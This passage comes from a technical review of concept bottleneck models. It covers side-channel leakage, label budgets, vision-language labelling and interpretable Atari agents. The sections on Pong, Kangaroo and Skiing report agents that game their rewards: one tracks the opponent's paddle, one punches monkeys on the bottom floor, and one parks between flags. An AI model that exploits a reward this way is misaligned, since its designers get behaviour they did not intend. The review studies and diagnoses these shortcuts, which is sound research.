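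Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that no property of the representation alone could guarantee useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on the answer predictor. The extra training term is meant to address the predictor's part, but it does not cover partial corrections. Verghese and colleagues measured the effect in bird recognition, with 80 lists of 50 attributes and 512 random orders of correction. Even with the extra term, 91.2% of the orders included at least one point where the model did worse than with no corrections. Adding their penalty on harmful steps reduced this to 51.4%. The harm was usually slight. The worst point raised the average loss by 0.0054 with the extra term alone and by 0.0004 with both.

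Shortcut learning is a more serious omission for alignment. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information may include features that only happen to correlate with the answer, but sets this aside as a general weakness of neural networks. Suppose a chest X-ray model diagnoses collapsed lungs partly by detecting chest drains through its side channel. It could still have accurate concepts, respond well to corrections and give sensible weights to the named signs of a collapsed lung, so testing for these properties would not reveal its reliance on drains. A strict bottleneck is not a sure defence, because its advantage on unfamiliar backgrounds disappeared when the concept list was incomplete.

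### Measuring reliance on the side channel

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a direct test in which they replace the side channel's output with something that does not depend on the image and count how often the model's answer stays the same. A model that keeps its answer on 60 of 100 images scores 0.6. A model can respond well to corrections and still score low, because it may use both the concepts and the side channel heavily, a possibility that Espinosa Zarlenga's tests do not rule out.

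Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even when the task was adding two handwritten digits and the concepts, the digits themselves, were sufficient. Debot and Marra then penalised disagreement between the answers with and without the side channel. With this penalty, models with a flexible answer predictor could add the digits accurately from the concepts alone. Models with a linear predictor were either accurate but dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but inaccurate.

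A weighted sum cannot express some rules. If the answer is "yes" only when exactly one of two concepts is true, no pair of weights gives the right answer in all four cases. A side channel can solve the problem by storing "first but not second" and "second but not first". So a simple, readable rule can lead a model to rely on unreadable inputs, even when the list of concepts is complete.

Reducing the dependence can leave accuracy almost unchanged. One of Debot and Marra's tasks was to judge whether a face in a photograph is young, using attributes such as grey hair. The most accurate linear model scored 84.9% without the penalty and 84.8% with it. The penalty moved most of the weight from unlabelled units to named attributes, so much of the unpenalised model's reliance on its side channel had been unnecessary.

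The dependence is harder to remove when the list has a real gap. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) classify pictures of ten types of clothing and accessories. The concepts used for prediction sort the ten types into six groups, such as "tops" for T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. A predictor that knows only the group can get one type right in each, which limits its accuracy to 60%. An ordinary bottleneck scored 91.2%, so its concept scores must have carried information beyond the group. The researchers' own model lets each concept influence only the relevant types. It scored 57.1% without a side channel and 92.4% with one, close to the 92.7% of an ordinary network. Its concept accuracy was 99.1% in both cases.

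This is a good argument for an explicit side channel. The ordinary bottleneck was nearly as accurate, but it mixed its extra information into the concepts, where a designer could not switch it off or easily measure it.

Kalampalikis and colleagues control the side channel by switching it off at random during training. They score how much of the model's predictive power comes from the concepts and how much from the side channel, and they aim for more than half to come from the concepts. Models that almost never trained without the side channel missed this target. Switching it off more often raised the concepts' share, and corrections then improved accuracy more. On complete lists, it also reduced accuracy slightly. On the clothing task, the model's accuracy stayed close to the ordinary network's even when the side channel was off for nearly all of training. Even when the concepts' share is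 high, 35 points of accuracy on this task still depend on the side channel.

The same researchers looked at when the side channel is active and found that its outputs varied a great deal for shirts, T-shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts do not distinguish from similar items. The outputs hardly varied for trousers and dresses, which can be identified from the concepts alone. The side channel therefore seems to help where the listed concepts are not enough to identify an item. It is not known whether it separates shirts from T-shirts by their collars or by some accident of how the pictures were made.

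### Taking the concepts from the trained network

Designers can also avoid writing the list in advance. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) start from an ordinary trained network and look for the concepts it already uses. They train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rebuilds the first one's activations from a set of units, only a few of which can be active for any image. Ideally, each unit then responds to one recognisable thing.

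GPT-4.1, a model that handles images and text, receives ten pictures that strongly activate one of the autoencoder's units and ten that do not, and proposes a name for the unit. It then marks the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 pictures. The researchers train a new concept layer on those labels instead of using the autoencoder's units directly, because a name is only a guess about what a unit responds to. A final linear layer uses few concepts for each decision.

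For the birds, this produced 278 concepts at about 16 cents each, or roughly $44 in total. When about five concepts accounted for 95% of each decision, the model named 73.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.7% for the original network. The best competing method, which took its concepts from a language model, reached 69.1% under the same restriction. On skin lesions, the model fell further behind the original network, scoring 72.8% against 79.4%. Lists written in advance did badly there partly because they included concepts that no photograph can show, such as "warm to the touch". In MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026), De Santis says that uninterpretable models still outperform the new method.

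Restricting each decision to a few concepts matters because the method still leaks information unrelated to the concepts' meanings. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concept names with random words and had the pictures labelled for those words, accuracy stayed far above chance. Random words did about as well as the real names when each decision used ten or more concepts, and the real names were clearly better only with three to five. The concept layer agreed well with GPT-4.1's labels on new pictures, but the researchers say they have no systematic way to check that it detects each concept as intended rather than a correlated feature.

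Extracted concepts also come from the network rather than from people, so extraction cannot supply a concept that the network never learned. From the chest X-ray network it might well extract "drain", which a radiologist could then recognise and remove. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) automates part of that check. After extracting concepts in a similar way, it has a language model score them and discards those that score badly, including descriptions of the background. The language model can reject a shortcut only if the concept's name reveals it.

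## Spending a limited budget of concept labels

If a network has not learned a concept, someone usually has to label examples of it, and labelling everything is expensive. Marking every attribute in the bird photographs takes about 3.7 million judgments. Few datasets come with such labels, which helps explain why 72 of the 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues examined used the bird dataset. A designer who can't afford to label everything has to decide which concepts to include, which examples to label for training, and which concepts to ask a person about once the system is in use.

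### Which concepts to list

A bad concept list is hard to repair later, because nobody can correct a concept the model doesn't include. Skirzyński and colleagues gave one bottleneck model the concepts in the true rule for their imaginary robots, including whether the feet are pointy or flat. A second model got the list that annotators would have written after looking at a sample, which instead named six of the ten foot shapes. The other four shapes appeared on 40% of the test robots. Correcting every concept without error lifted the first model above an ordinary network but left the second about 2 percentage points below it. With the second list, three designs that let extra information bypass the concepts also failed to beat the ordinary network.

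*AnyBottle* (2026) builds a list of concepts one at a time, using an ordinary network as a teacher. Each round adds the concept that best explains the cases where the bottleneck still fails and its output differs from the teacher's. The finished model can use just the first few concepts for easy inputs and more for hard ones.

For agents, *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) favours concepts that separate situations calling for different actions. In a game with a locked door, the agent needs to know whether the door is open but not what colour the walls are, however easy the colour is to label. Both methods choose from a pool of candidate concepts, so they cannot find concepts outside it.

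### Which game states to label

An agent generates its own training data as it plays, which complicates labeling. An earlier method, CPM, trains a game-playing agent with a concept bottleneck but needs the true concept values for every game state the agent encounters. In practice this takes 1 to 15 million labels, where one label covers all the concepts in one state. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reached similar rewards with 300 to 5,000 labels.

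In these agents, a network *g* reads the concept values from the screen, and a second network *f* uses those values to choose an action.

1. Divide the label budget equally among several rounds.
2. Let the current agent play, and keep each state it meets with a small probability, until there are several times as many states as the round can pay to label. Skipping most states avoids long runs of nearly identical screens.
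3. Train five separate concept predictors on the labels bought so far.
4. Buy labels for a small batch of states on which the five disagree most. Retrain them and repeat until the round's money runs out.
5. Train *g* on all the labels, then freeze it.
6. Train *f* by trial and error, using the game's reward. The improved agent collects the states for the next round.

For a concept with a fixed set of values, the disagreement about a state *s* among *N* predictors is

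$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\tilde g_i(s) = c\big]$$

If three of the five predictors classify a door as open and two classify it as closed, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If all five agree, it is 0. For continuous concepts, such as the angle of a pole, the disagreement is the variance of the predictions.

Labeling in rounds matters because an agent sees little of the game early in training. In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. If it used all its labels at the start, it might have few examples of what lies beyond the door. For DoorKey, LICORICE splits its 300 labels over two rounds, each time choosing 150 states to label from 1,500 candidates.

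The table compares it with two simpler ways to use the same label budget. "Random" labels randomly chosen states, and "disagreement" uses the whole budget at the start on states where its predictors disagree. Rewards are percentages of the reward an agent gets when it learns from the true concept values. Concept errors are the percentage of wrong values, except for the pole, where they are mean squared errors.

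| Game | Labels | CPM's labels | Reward: random | Reward: disagreement | Reward: LICORICE | Error: random | Error: disagreement | Error: LICORICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 4 million | 34 | 36 | 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 4 million | 89 | 76 | 99 | 27 | 39 | 5 |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 1 million | 98 | 99 | 99 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 96 | 83 | 100 | 14 | 20 | 5 |
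| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 94 | 94 | 100 | 60 | 57 | 24 |

LICORICE gained nothing in DynamicObstacles, where the agent avoids two moving balls on a 3 × 3 grid, probably because any 300 states would cover so small a world. But with only 100 labels, LICORICE earned 96% of the maximum reward there, compared with 82% for disagreement and 34% for random selection. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021) similarly found that careful selection of labels helped most when positive examples of a concept were rare, and that random selection did well for common concepts such as "near".

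Choosing states to label only by predictor disagreement did worse than random selection in DoorKey and Boxing, probably because the disputed states were often near-copies of one another. When Ye and colleagues removed the skipping in step 2, LICORICE's reward in DoorKey fell from 99% to 78%, about the same as with disagreement alone. In the pole task, using multiple rounds mattered most, and reward was only 53% with a single round. In Boxing, removing any one part lowered reward by at most two points.

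In the Pong experiment, a designer who watched only the reward would have stopped collecting labels too early. With 1,000 labels, the agent earned 99% of the maximum reward, but 65% of its concept values were wrong. Another 4,000 labels cut that error to 24% and added one point of reward. The error measure is strict, since it counts a ball position as wrong if it is off by a single step out of 176, but a person who wants to correct the agent still needs its concept values to be accurate.

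Image classifiers show the same split. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), models that had concept labels and outlines for only 5% of the training images stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their full task accuracy. Their concept accuracy, however, kept rising as the researchers added labels. According to *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), bird classifiers keep more of their accuracy with few labels if their internal features already separate the concepts cleanly. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) applies selective labelling to reward models.

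The labels for the main LICORICE results came from the games' code and memory, not from people, and a person could not judge some of them by eye. One Pong concept is the paddle's jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes, which has 704 possible values. For simpler concepts, needing fewer labels would save people a lot of time. An expert in the 2021 study answered 100 labelling questions in two minutes. At that speed, labelling DoorKey's 12 concepts would take 72 minutes for LICORICE's 300 states and 16,000 hours for CPM's 4 million.

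### Which question to ask next

Koh and colleagues corrected the concepts of every knee X-ray in the same order. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose the questions separately for each image. Their rule gives every concept *i* that nobody has checked yet a score:

$$\text{score}_i = \alpha\,U_i + \beta\,E_i - \gamma\,q_i$$

*U*ᵢ is the model's uncertainty about the concept, *E*ᵢ is how much the answer is expected to change once the concept is known, and *q*ᵢ is the cost of asking. The researchers scale all three from 0 to 1 and tune the weights α, β and γ on images set aside for this. The system asks about the concept with the highest score, enters the reply, recomputes the scores and repeats until the budget runs out.

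In one of Chauhan and colleagues' tasks, the model uses 13 possible findings to decide whether a chest X-ray is normal. After consulting specialists, they set the cost of labeling a finding at 1 if it is very easy to label, 3 if it is moderately difficult and 10 if it is very difficult. A layperson can spot a fracture or a support device, but identifying an enlarged heart takes a nurse or physician, and some findings require a radiologist.

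Suppose three findings have the values below, with all weights equal to 1 and costs divided by 10.

| Finding | Uncertainty | Effect on answer | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint lung lesion | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Support device | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The lesion is the most informative finding, but asking about the heart is a better use of the budget. A budget of 10 covers one question about the lesion or three that each use as much of the budget as the heart question. This ranking depends on γ. If γ is 0.5, the lesion scores 1.2 and the heart 1.15, so the system calls the radiologist. Someone has to set γ by deciding how much accuracy a radiologist's time is worth.

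On bird, chest X-ray and knee images, choosing questions for each image beat asking them in a fixed order, which beat choosing them at random. With five questions, the paper reports a gain of 5–10% over competitive methods in its abstract and 20–25% over any fixed order in its results. Taking the cost of each question into account gave more accuracy for the same spending. A comparison method that used the correct answer to pick its questions did noticeably better, so a better rule for choosing questions could gain more.

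The printed formula for *E*ᵢ is flawed because it averages the answer's probability over the possible values of the concept before measuring the distance from the current probability. If a reply is equally likely to move the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 or to 0.1, the average is still 0.5 and the measured effect is zero. For a perfectly consistent model, this would happen with every concept. The measure still improved on a fixed order when used alone, perhaps because the answer predictor was trained on true values and responds unevenly to the in-between values it receives in use.

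The bird results also depend on labels that describe the species rather than the photograph. For a bird in shadow, the system asked about the colour under the tail, which neither the model nor a person could easily see in the photograph. For chest X-rays, the 13 findings and the verdict "no finding" come from the same radiologist's report, so a reply can reveal much of the answer. Chauhan and colleagues did not run a trial with people.

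### Checking combinations, and knowing when to stop

Concepts often matter in combination, which a weighted sum cannot express. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a set of small decision trees to imitate the part of the model that turns concepts into answers. Each path through a tree tests up to three concepts. For each example, the system finds the paths whose contributions differ most between the possible answers, and a person checks the concepts on those paths.

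The trees are initially slightly less accurate on birds than the original linear model (75.9% against 79.8%). Once people can correct concepts, the trees overtake it after three combinations. On birds with unfamiliar backgrounds, the trees need seven combinations to match the accuracy that the linear model reaches with thirty. Part of this advantage arises because the trees take a plain yes or no as a correction, while the linear model takes a high or low score from its training range.

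Shen and colleagues also tried the method on news articles and restaurant reviews, after three doctoral students had labelled the concepts in a small set of misclassified texts. Ranking concepts by their weights in the linear model did worse than picking them at random. Ranking them with the trees took fewer corrections and corrected the predictions for some texts that the other rankings could not. In one review, the model had wrongly detected a remark about the customer's expectations and predicted five stars instead of four, and only the tree ranking led to the right fix.

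More checking can also cost more than it is worth. Skirzyński and colleagues measure this with Sudoku boards, which a model has to accept or reject. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. The model must be right on 99% of the boards it decides, and it may leave the rest to a person. The measure of its usefulness is

$$\text{work saved} = \text{share of boards decided} - \text{average share of concepts checked}$$

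An ordinary network decided 2.6% of the boards, and a standard bottleneck decided 79.8% without help. When a person checked up to three concepts on each board the bottleneck had left undecided, it decided 84.0%, and the work saved rose from 79.8% to 81.9%. When the person checked every concept on those boards, it decided 88.5%, but the work saved fell to 74.5%. These averages vary a good deal between training runs, and one of the other designs did benefit from full checking. The results still show why a budget should count the time a person spends checking, since full checking let the bottleneck decide more boards but saved less work than no checking.

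### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, can label concepts at a fraction of the cost of human labelers. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o to label concepts for LICORICE. The resulting agents earned 83% of the maximum reward in DoorKey and 88% in DynamicObstacles, but less than 25% in the other three games. GPT-4o was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open. More labels didn't reliably help, and in Boxing the reward fell from 34% to 22% as the label budget tripled. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models would probably do better.

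A 2025 evaluation by Debole and colleagues compared machine labels with expert ones on three sets of images. The best labeller of bird attributes, Grounding DINO, was right in 97% of the cases where it reported an attribute, and it found 90% of the attributes present. The best model's figures were 69% and 67% on celebrity faces, and 32% and 30% on computer-drawn shapes. The shapes are simple but look unlike the photographs such models learn from. Accurate labels on one dataset are therefore only weak evidence that a model will label another accurately.

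The problem did not show up in task scores. On the shapes, a bottleneck trained on machine labels scored 0.96 on the task, close to the 0.99 of one trained on expert labels, but its concept score was 0.31 compared with 0.99 (1 is perfect). Leakage varied by dataset and method. On the faces, models trained on machine labels had leakage scores from 0.42 to 0.99, compared with 0.41 for expert labels. On the birds, their scores were at most 0.02, below the 0.10 of the model trained on expert labels. Label quality matters for language models too, since Steerling-8B also learned its concepts from automatic labels.

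Leakage can make a model less accurate when a human corrects its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues had CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, label the concepts of their robots. A bottleneck with these labels was right 71.9% of the time. Accuracy fell to 60.8% when an error-free oracle corrected at most one concept per robot, and to 53.6% when it corrected all of them. The researchers then rounded the model's own scores to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount although no concept had changed, so the drop came from erasing information hidden in the scores. A designer who saves money on labels may therefore find that paying an expert to correct the model makes it worse.

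Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, combine the two sources. They ignore the vision-language model's own labels and keep its *embedding*, the list of numbers by which it represents each image. People label a few images, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process spreads those labels to other images according to how close their embeddings are. The similarity of two embeddings *z* and *z*′ is proportional to

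$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z'\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

where training sets the length ρ. A labelled image at distance ρ has a relative weight of about 0.61, and one at distance 3ρ only about 0.01. Far from any labelled image, the estimate becomes uncertain, and the method uses this to decide what to ask. It starts with 40 fully labelled images. In each of five further rounds, it draws 95 new images and buys labels for the most uncertain concepts in them, spending as much as 60 full images would cost.

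The table gives F1 scores for the concepts, with 1 as the best possible.

| Images | Best with machine labels only | Ordinary bottleneck, 340 labelled images | Combined method | Ordinary bottleneck, all images labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

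A modest amount of human labelling thus produced much better concepts than machine labels alone, except on the birds, where the machine labels were already good. Even so, labelling 340 bird photographs with 112 attributes each takes 38,080 judgments. Most of the benefit came from spreading the labels through a good embedding, and selecting uncertain concepts to label contributed little. With the CLIP embeddings in the table, selection raised concept scores by 1 to 3 points over labelling random images in full. With DINO embeddings, it made no difference on birds and lowered the scores by 2 to 4 points on the other datasets.

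### Would task labels have done more?

The money spent on concept labels could instead buy more task labels, such as species names or X-ray grades. Koh and colleagues' analysis of a simple linear task gives a rough idea of the tradeoff. In their example with 10 concepts, the bottleneck had at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error when both learned from the same number of images. But the bottleneck needs 11 labels per image, while the standard model needs one. If images are free and all labels cost the same, the same budget gives the standard model 11 times as many images, which divides its excess error by 11. The bound on the bottleneck's excess error then rises from 0.1 to 1.1 times the standard model's, so the bottleneck is no longer guaranteed to do better. If a concept label costs a fifth as much as a task label, labeling an image for the bottleneck costs as much as 3 task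 labels instead of 11, and the bound is 0.3.

The cost of a concept label relative to a task label therefore matters a great deal, and it differs between tasks. Almost anyone can judge the colour of a bird's wing, but naming the species may take an expert. A radiologist who can confirm a single finding, however, could probably also say whether the X-ray is normal.

None of these studies compares concept labels with task labels of equal cost. Ye and colleagues do not report an agent that learns from the screen without concepts. Because their game supplies rewards without human labelling, the money for concept labels would otherwise go to more playing time or human demonstrations. Debole and colleagues assume that every training image already has a task label. Skirzyński and colleagues include an ordinary network but do not give it extra task labels to match the cost of the concepts. Their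 Sudoku measure comes closest to such a comparison for corrections made while the model is in use, because it compares the cost of checking concepts with the cost of having a person check the whole board.

Concept labels can also expose confusions that an equal-cost test of accuracy would miss. In the self-driving example, they would reveal that a network confuses pedestrians with red lights, which no number of further stop-or-go decisions would show.

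## A Pong agent that followed its opponent instead of the ball

An agent can have accurate values for every concept it needs and still act on the wrong one. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes an example in Pong, a video game in which two paddles slide up and down at opposite sides of the screen and a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle. An agent given the positions of the ball and both paddles learned to win by lining its paddle up with its opponent's and largely ignoring the ball.

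### From objects to actions

Delfosse and colleagues call their agents SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. Bottlenecks for images usually describe single objects, but a game also requires an agent to follow how objects move relative to each other. A SCoBot therefore computes its concepts in two steps before it chooses an action:

$$s \xrightarrow{\;\omega\;} \Omega \xrightarrow{\;\mu\;} \Gamma \xrightarrow{\;\rho\;} a$$

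The first step, ω, turns the latest screens *s* into a list of objects Ω. Each object has a category (such as "ball"), a size, a colour, and a current and previous position. The second step, μ, applies human-written formulas to compute relations Γ, such as the vertical distance between two objects or an object's speed. The last step, ρ, chooses the action *a*.

In these experiments, training changes only the last step. The object data come from the game's memory and the formulas are fixed, so the concepts cannot pick up hidden information or come to mean something other than their names. A small neural network with two layers of 64 units first learns by trial and error which action to take. An algorithm called VIPER then fits a decision tree to the network's choices, and the tree plays the game. For any move, a person can read the conditions that led to it. In a skiing game, for example,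 the agent once steered right because its horizontal distance to the left flag was above 15 pixels.

A tree needs the relations more than a network does, because each test in a tree compares a single number with a threshold. If that number is the vertical distance between paddle and ball, one test is enough to determine whether the ball is higher. A tree that has only the two positions needs a long series of tests to approximate the same comparison, whereas a network can subtract one position from the other. When the researchers removed the relations, the network version became significantly worse at one of nine games, while the trees became worse at six.

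### Nine Atari games

The researchers trained SCoBots on nine Atari games for 20 million frames each and repeated every run with three random seeds. For comparison, they used the same learning algorithm, PPO, to train ordinary agents that saw only the screen image. They also trained "guided" SCoBots, removing concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, adding rewards. The table gives average scores for five of the games.

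| Game | Image-based | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −17,098 | −4,336 |

SCoBots mostly matched or beat the image-based agents, so restricting an agent to named concepts need not hurt its performance. But some of the image-based agents were weak. In Kangaroo, the researchers' own image-based agents scored 13,297 under an older setup that does not randomly repeat the agent's last action. The paper gives no SCoBot scores for that setup.

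Removing concepts cut average training time from about 12.5 hours to 7.6 and more than doubled the Seaquest score, but the Boxing score fell from 97 to 69. The concepts removed in Boxing included previous positions and speeds, which left the guided agent with no information about movement and may explain the drop.

### What the tree revealed

When the researchers read the tree's decisions in Pong, they found that it compared the heights of the two paddles. They then noticed that the game moves the opponent to follow the ball, with a small delay. To measure how closely, they let a randomly acting agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions every tenth frame. The correlation between the opponent's height and the ball's was 99.6%. It may be lower against a skilled player, whose shots are harder to follow. The ball also flickers on the screen, and the researchers think this made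 the opponent's paddle a more reliable indicator of the ball's height than the ball itself.

Suppose the ball is 100 pixels from the top of the screen, the opponent's paddle is at 102 and the agent's paddle is at 130. An agent that follows the ball moves up, and so does one that follows the opponent. If the opponent has instead stopped at 160, the agent that follows the ball still moves up, but the one that follows the opponent moves down and misses the ball, because its paddle is only 16 pixels tall.

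Delfosse and colleagues tested this with altered versions of Pong from *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of 50 variations on 16 Atari games. In one version, the opponent is invisible but still plays. SCoBots and image-based agents trained on ordinary Pong both fell to the level of random play, but they might have failed only because they had never seen a screen without an opponent. Agents also fail in the other version, where the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, which is when the agent has to get into position. This is a cleaner test because everything stays visible.

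The image-based agents had shown no sign of a problem. The researchers had made importance maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect an agent's choice, and these highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect for a good player. But these maps show which parts of the image an agent is sensitive to, not how it uses them, so they could not distinguish an agent that watches the ball from one that mainly copies the opponent.

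### Removing the opponent

To repair the agent, the researchers removed the opponent from its list of objects and trained again. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. The second result follows from the design, since the agent never receives the opponent's position. The experiment was needed to show that the agent could still win without that information, which it did by returning the ball at steep angles that the opponent struggles to reach.

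Another fix was to leave the choice of concepts unchanged and reward the agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball. With this reward, an agent at the start of training hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,200, and the trained agent did not rely on the opponent.

Human concepts alone had not prevented the wrong strategy. The original SCoBot had the ball's position and its distance from the paddle, yet it failed as badly as the image-based agents. The concepts did let a person see the mistake in the tree and remove the opponent from the list, but that person had to know that the agent should follow the ball. Few people would have removed the opponent in advance, because tracking the opponent is useful in most two-player games.

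The concepts probably helped more with finding the shortcut than with fixing it, because researchers who know about it can also hide the opponent from an image-based agent during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which image-based agents performed equally well when trained directly on each altered version of Pong.

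### Rewards built from concepts

In Kangaroo, the fault lay in the game's scoring. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. Punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Deleting a concept would not help here. Delfosse and colleagues instead added a reward computed from the concepts, which in general has the form

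$$R^{\text{exp}} = \sum_{g\in\Gamma} \alpha_g\, g$$

where each *g* is the value of one relation and α_g is a weight that a person chooses. A positive weight rewards the agent for a high value and a negative weight penalises it.

With the added reward, the guided agents completed the level in all of the test runs. The image-based agents and the unguided SCoBots did not, even though their scores were fairly high. The guided agents also had fewer concepts and fewer possible actions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward. The paper describes the reward as based on the distance to the joey, but its code rewards the agent for moving left on some floors, right on the others, and upwards everywhere. This nearly gives the agent the route, and designing such a reward requires a person who already knows the level.

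Such rewards are easy to get wrong. In Skiing, the game gives credit for passing between pairs of flags only at the end of the run, and agents rarely work out what earned it. The researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them and stay there. After they added a reward for speed, it skied the course and came fairly close to the human score. The agent had used a clear concept, "near the flags", but maximising it was not what the researchers wanted. The same risk applies to reward functions that a system learns from people.

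### Whether explicit concepts make the shortcut less likely

Blüml and colleagues tested whether the form of the input affects which strategy an agent learns. They trained agents on ordinary Pong with six kinds of input, then changed the opponent. Pong scores run from −21, a total defeat, to 21.

| Input | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops moving | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 21 | −4.4 | – |
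| Image with the background blacked out | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Objects as identical white boxes | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by category | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate image for each category | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The agents given a list of properties, the input closest to what a SCoBot receives, did worst. Delfosse and colleagues had presented explicit concepts as the way to resolve the Pong problem, but Blüml and colleagues dispute that they are necessary. Their explanation is that an image network combines neighbouring pixels, and the ball is next to the agent's paddle when it bounces, so the network tends to use the ball. In a list, the opponent's vertical position is as easy to read as the ball's. This explanation is incomplete, because the agents that saw the full screen had the same kind of network and still did badly. Blacking out the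 background also did not protect agents in every game. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, agents that saw the blacked-out background did much worse when the traffic behaved differently.

Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, accept that describing a game through objects does not separate the ball from the opponent. They propose working out which variables in the game cause which, and built a program that searches the game's memory for the formulas behind each movement. In Pong, the program made a version of the agent's mistake. It selected a formula in which the opponent moves at the ball's speed, because that formula is simple and nearly always right. The opponent actually moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. Ordinary play contains few moments that would distinguish the two rules, so the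 researchers suggest having the program change the ball's speed in memory and check whether the opponent's movement changes directly.

### Later tests on more agents and games

The problem also occurs in other games and with other training methods. In the SCoBots experiments, image-based agents trained with DQN, a different learning algorithm, did about as badly when the opponent was hidden. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) showed that standard agents systematically lose performance when researchers simplify a game. Dillies and colleagues point out that people have no trouble adapting to such simplified versions.

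In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules, for instance to penalise punching in Kangaroo. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the games and again found that performance mostly fell when they changed a game. Agents also learned the same shortcut in the rewritten Kangaroo as in the original. Training for 100 million steps takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, so searching for such shortcuts is now much faster. All of these follow-ups come from overlapping teams that include Delfosse, and independent groups have yet to confirm them.

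### Near-perfect objects and simple games

In the main experiments, a program read the objects from the game's memory almost without error, so the SCoBots did not have to recognise them. LICORICE's agents had to learn their concepts from the screen. To imitate an imperfect detector, Delfosse and colleagues dropped 5% of the objects at random and shifted positions by a few pixels. Agents learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. However, this test used the neural networks, not the decision trees that people can read. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) presents SCoBots that detect objects with a network trained without labels.

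The researchers also simulated the experts, choosing which concepts to remove and writing the extra rewards themselves. They did not study whether other people could inspect an agent and correct it. They already suspected that the agent might rely on the opponent when they designed their tests, and Pong has only a few objects to check. In a system with thousands of concepts, a person would have to notice one suspicious comparison among many reasonable ones.

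Even some Atari games cannot be fully described by a list of objects. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player has to find a way through a maze, but the positions of the player and the ghosts do not show where the walls are. Delfosse and colleagues leave concepts like the maze's layout to future work.

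## Robots and reward models given features people care about

In Kangaroo, a person wrote the extra reward by hand and chose how much each concept should count. That is too rigid for a robot in a home, where a user may want a mug carried low one day in case it slips, and high the next day to keep it above a steaming meal. Many robots therefore infer the reward from what people do. Designers still usually choose the variables that the reward can depend on, which roboticists call *features*. A feature is a concept with a numerical value, such as a cup's height above the table. *Feature injection* means giving a reward function, a policy or a hidden layer a feature to depend on.

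### Inferring a preference from a push

As in Kangaroo, the reward is usually a weighted sum:

$$R_\theta(\tau)=\sum_i \theta_i\,\Phi_i(\tau)$$

Here τ is a path of the robot's arm, Φᵢ(τ) is the total value of feature *i* along that path, and θᵢ is the feature's weight. If a person pushes the arm from its planned path τ onto another path τ_H, the robot takes this as evidence that the person prefers the new path. It changes the weights in the direction of the difference:

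$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\tau_H)-\Phi(\tau)\big)$$

The number α sets how much one push counts. (If the sum is a cost to keep low, the plus becomes a minus.)

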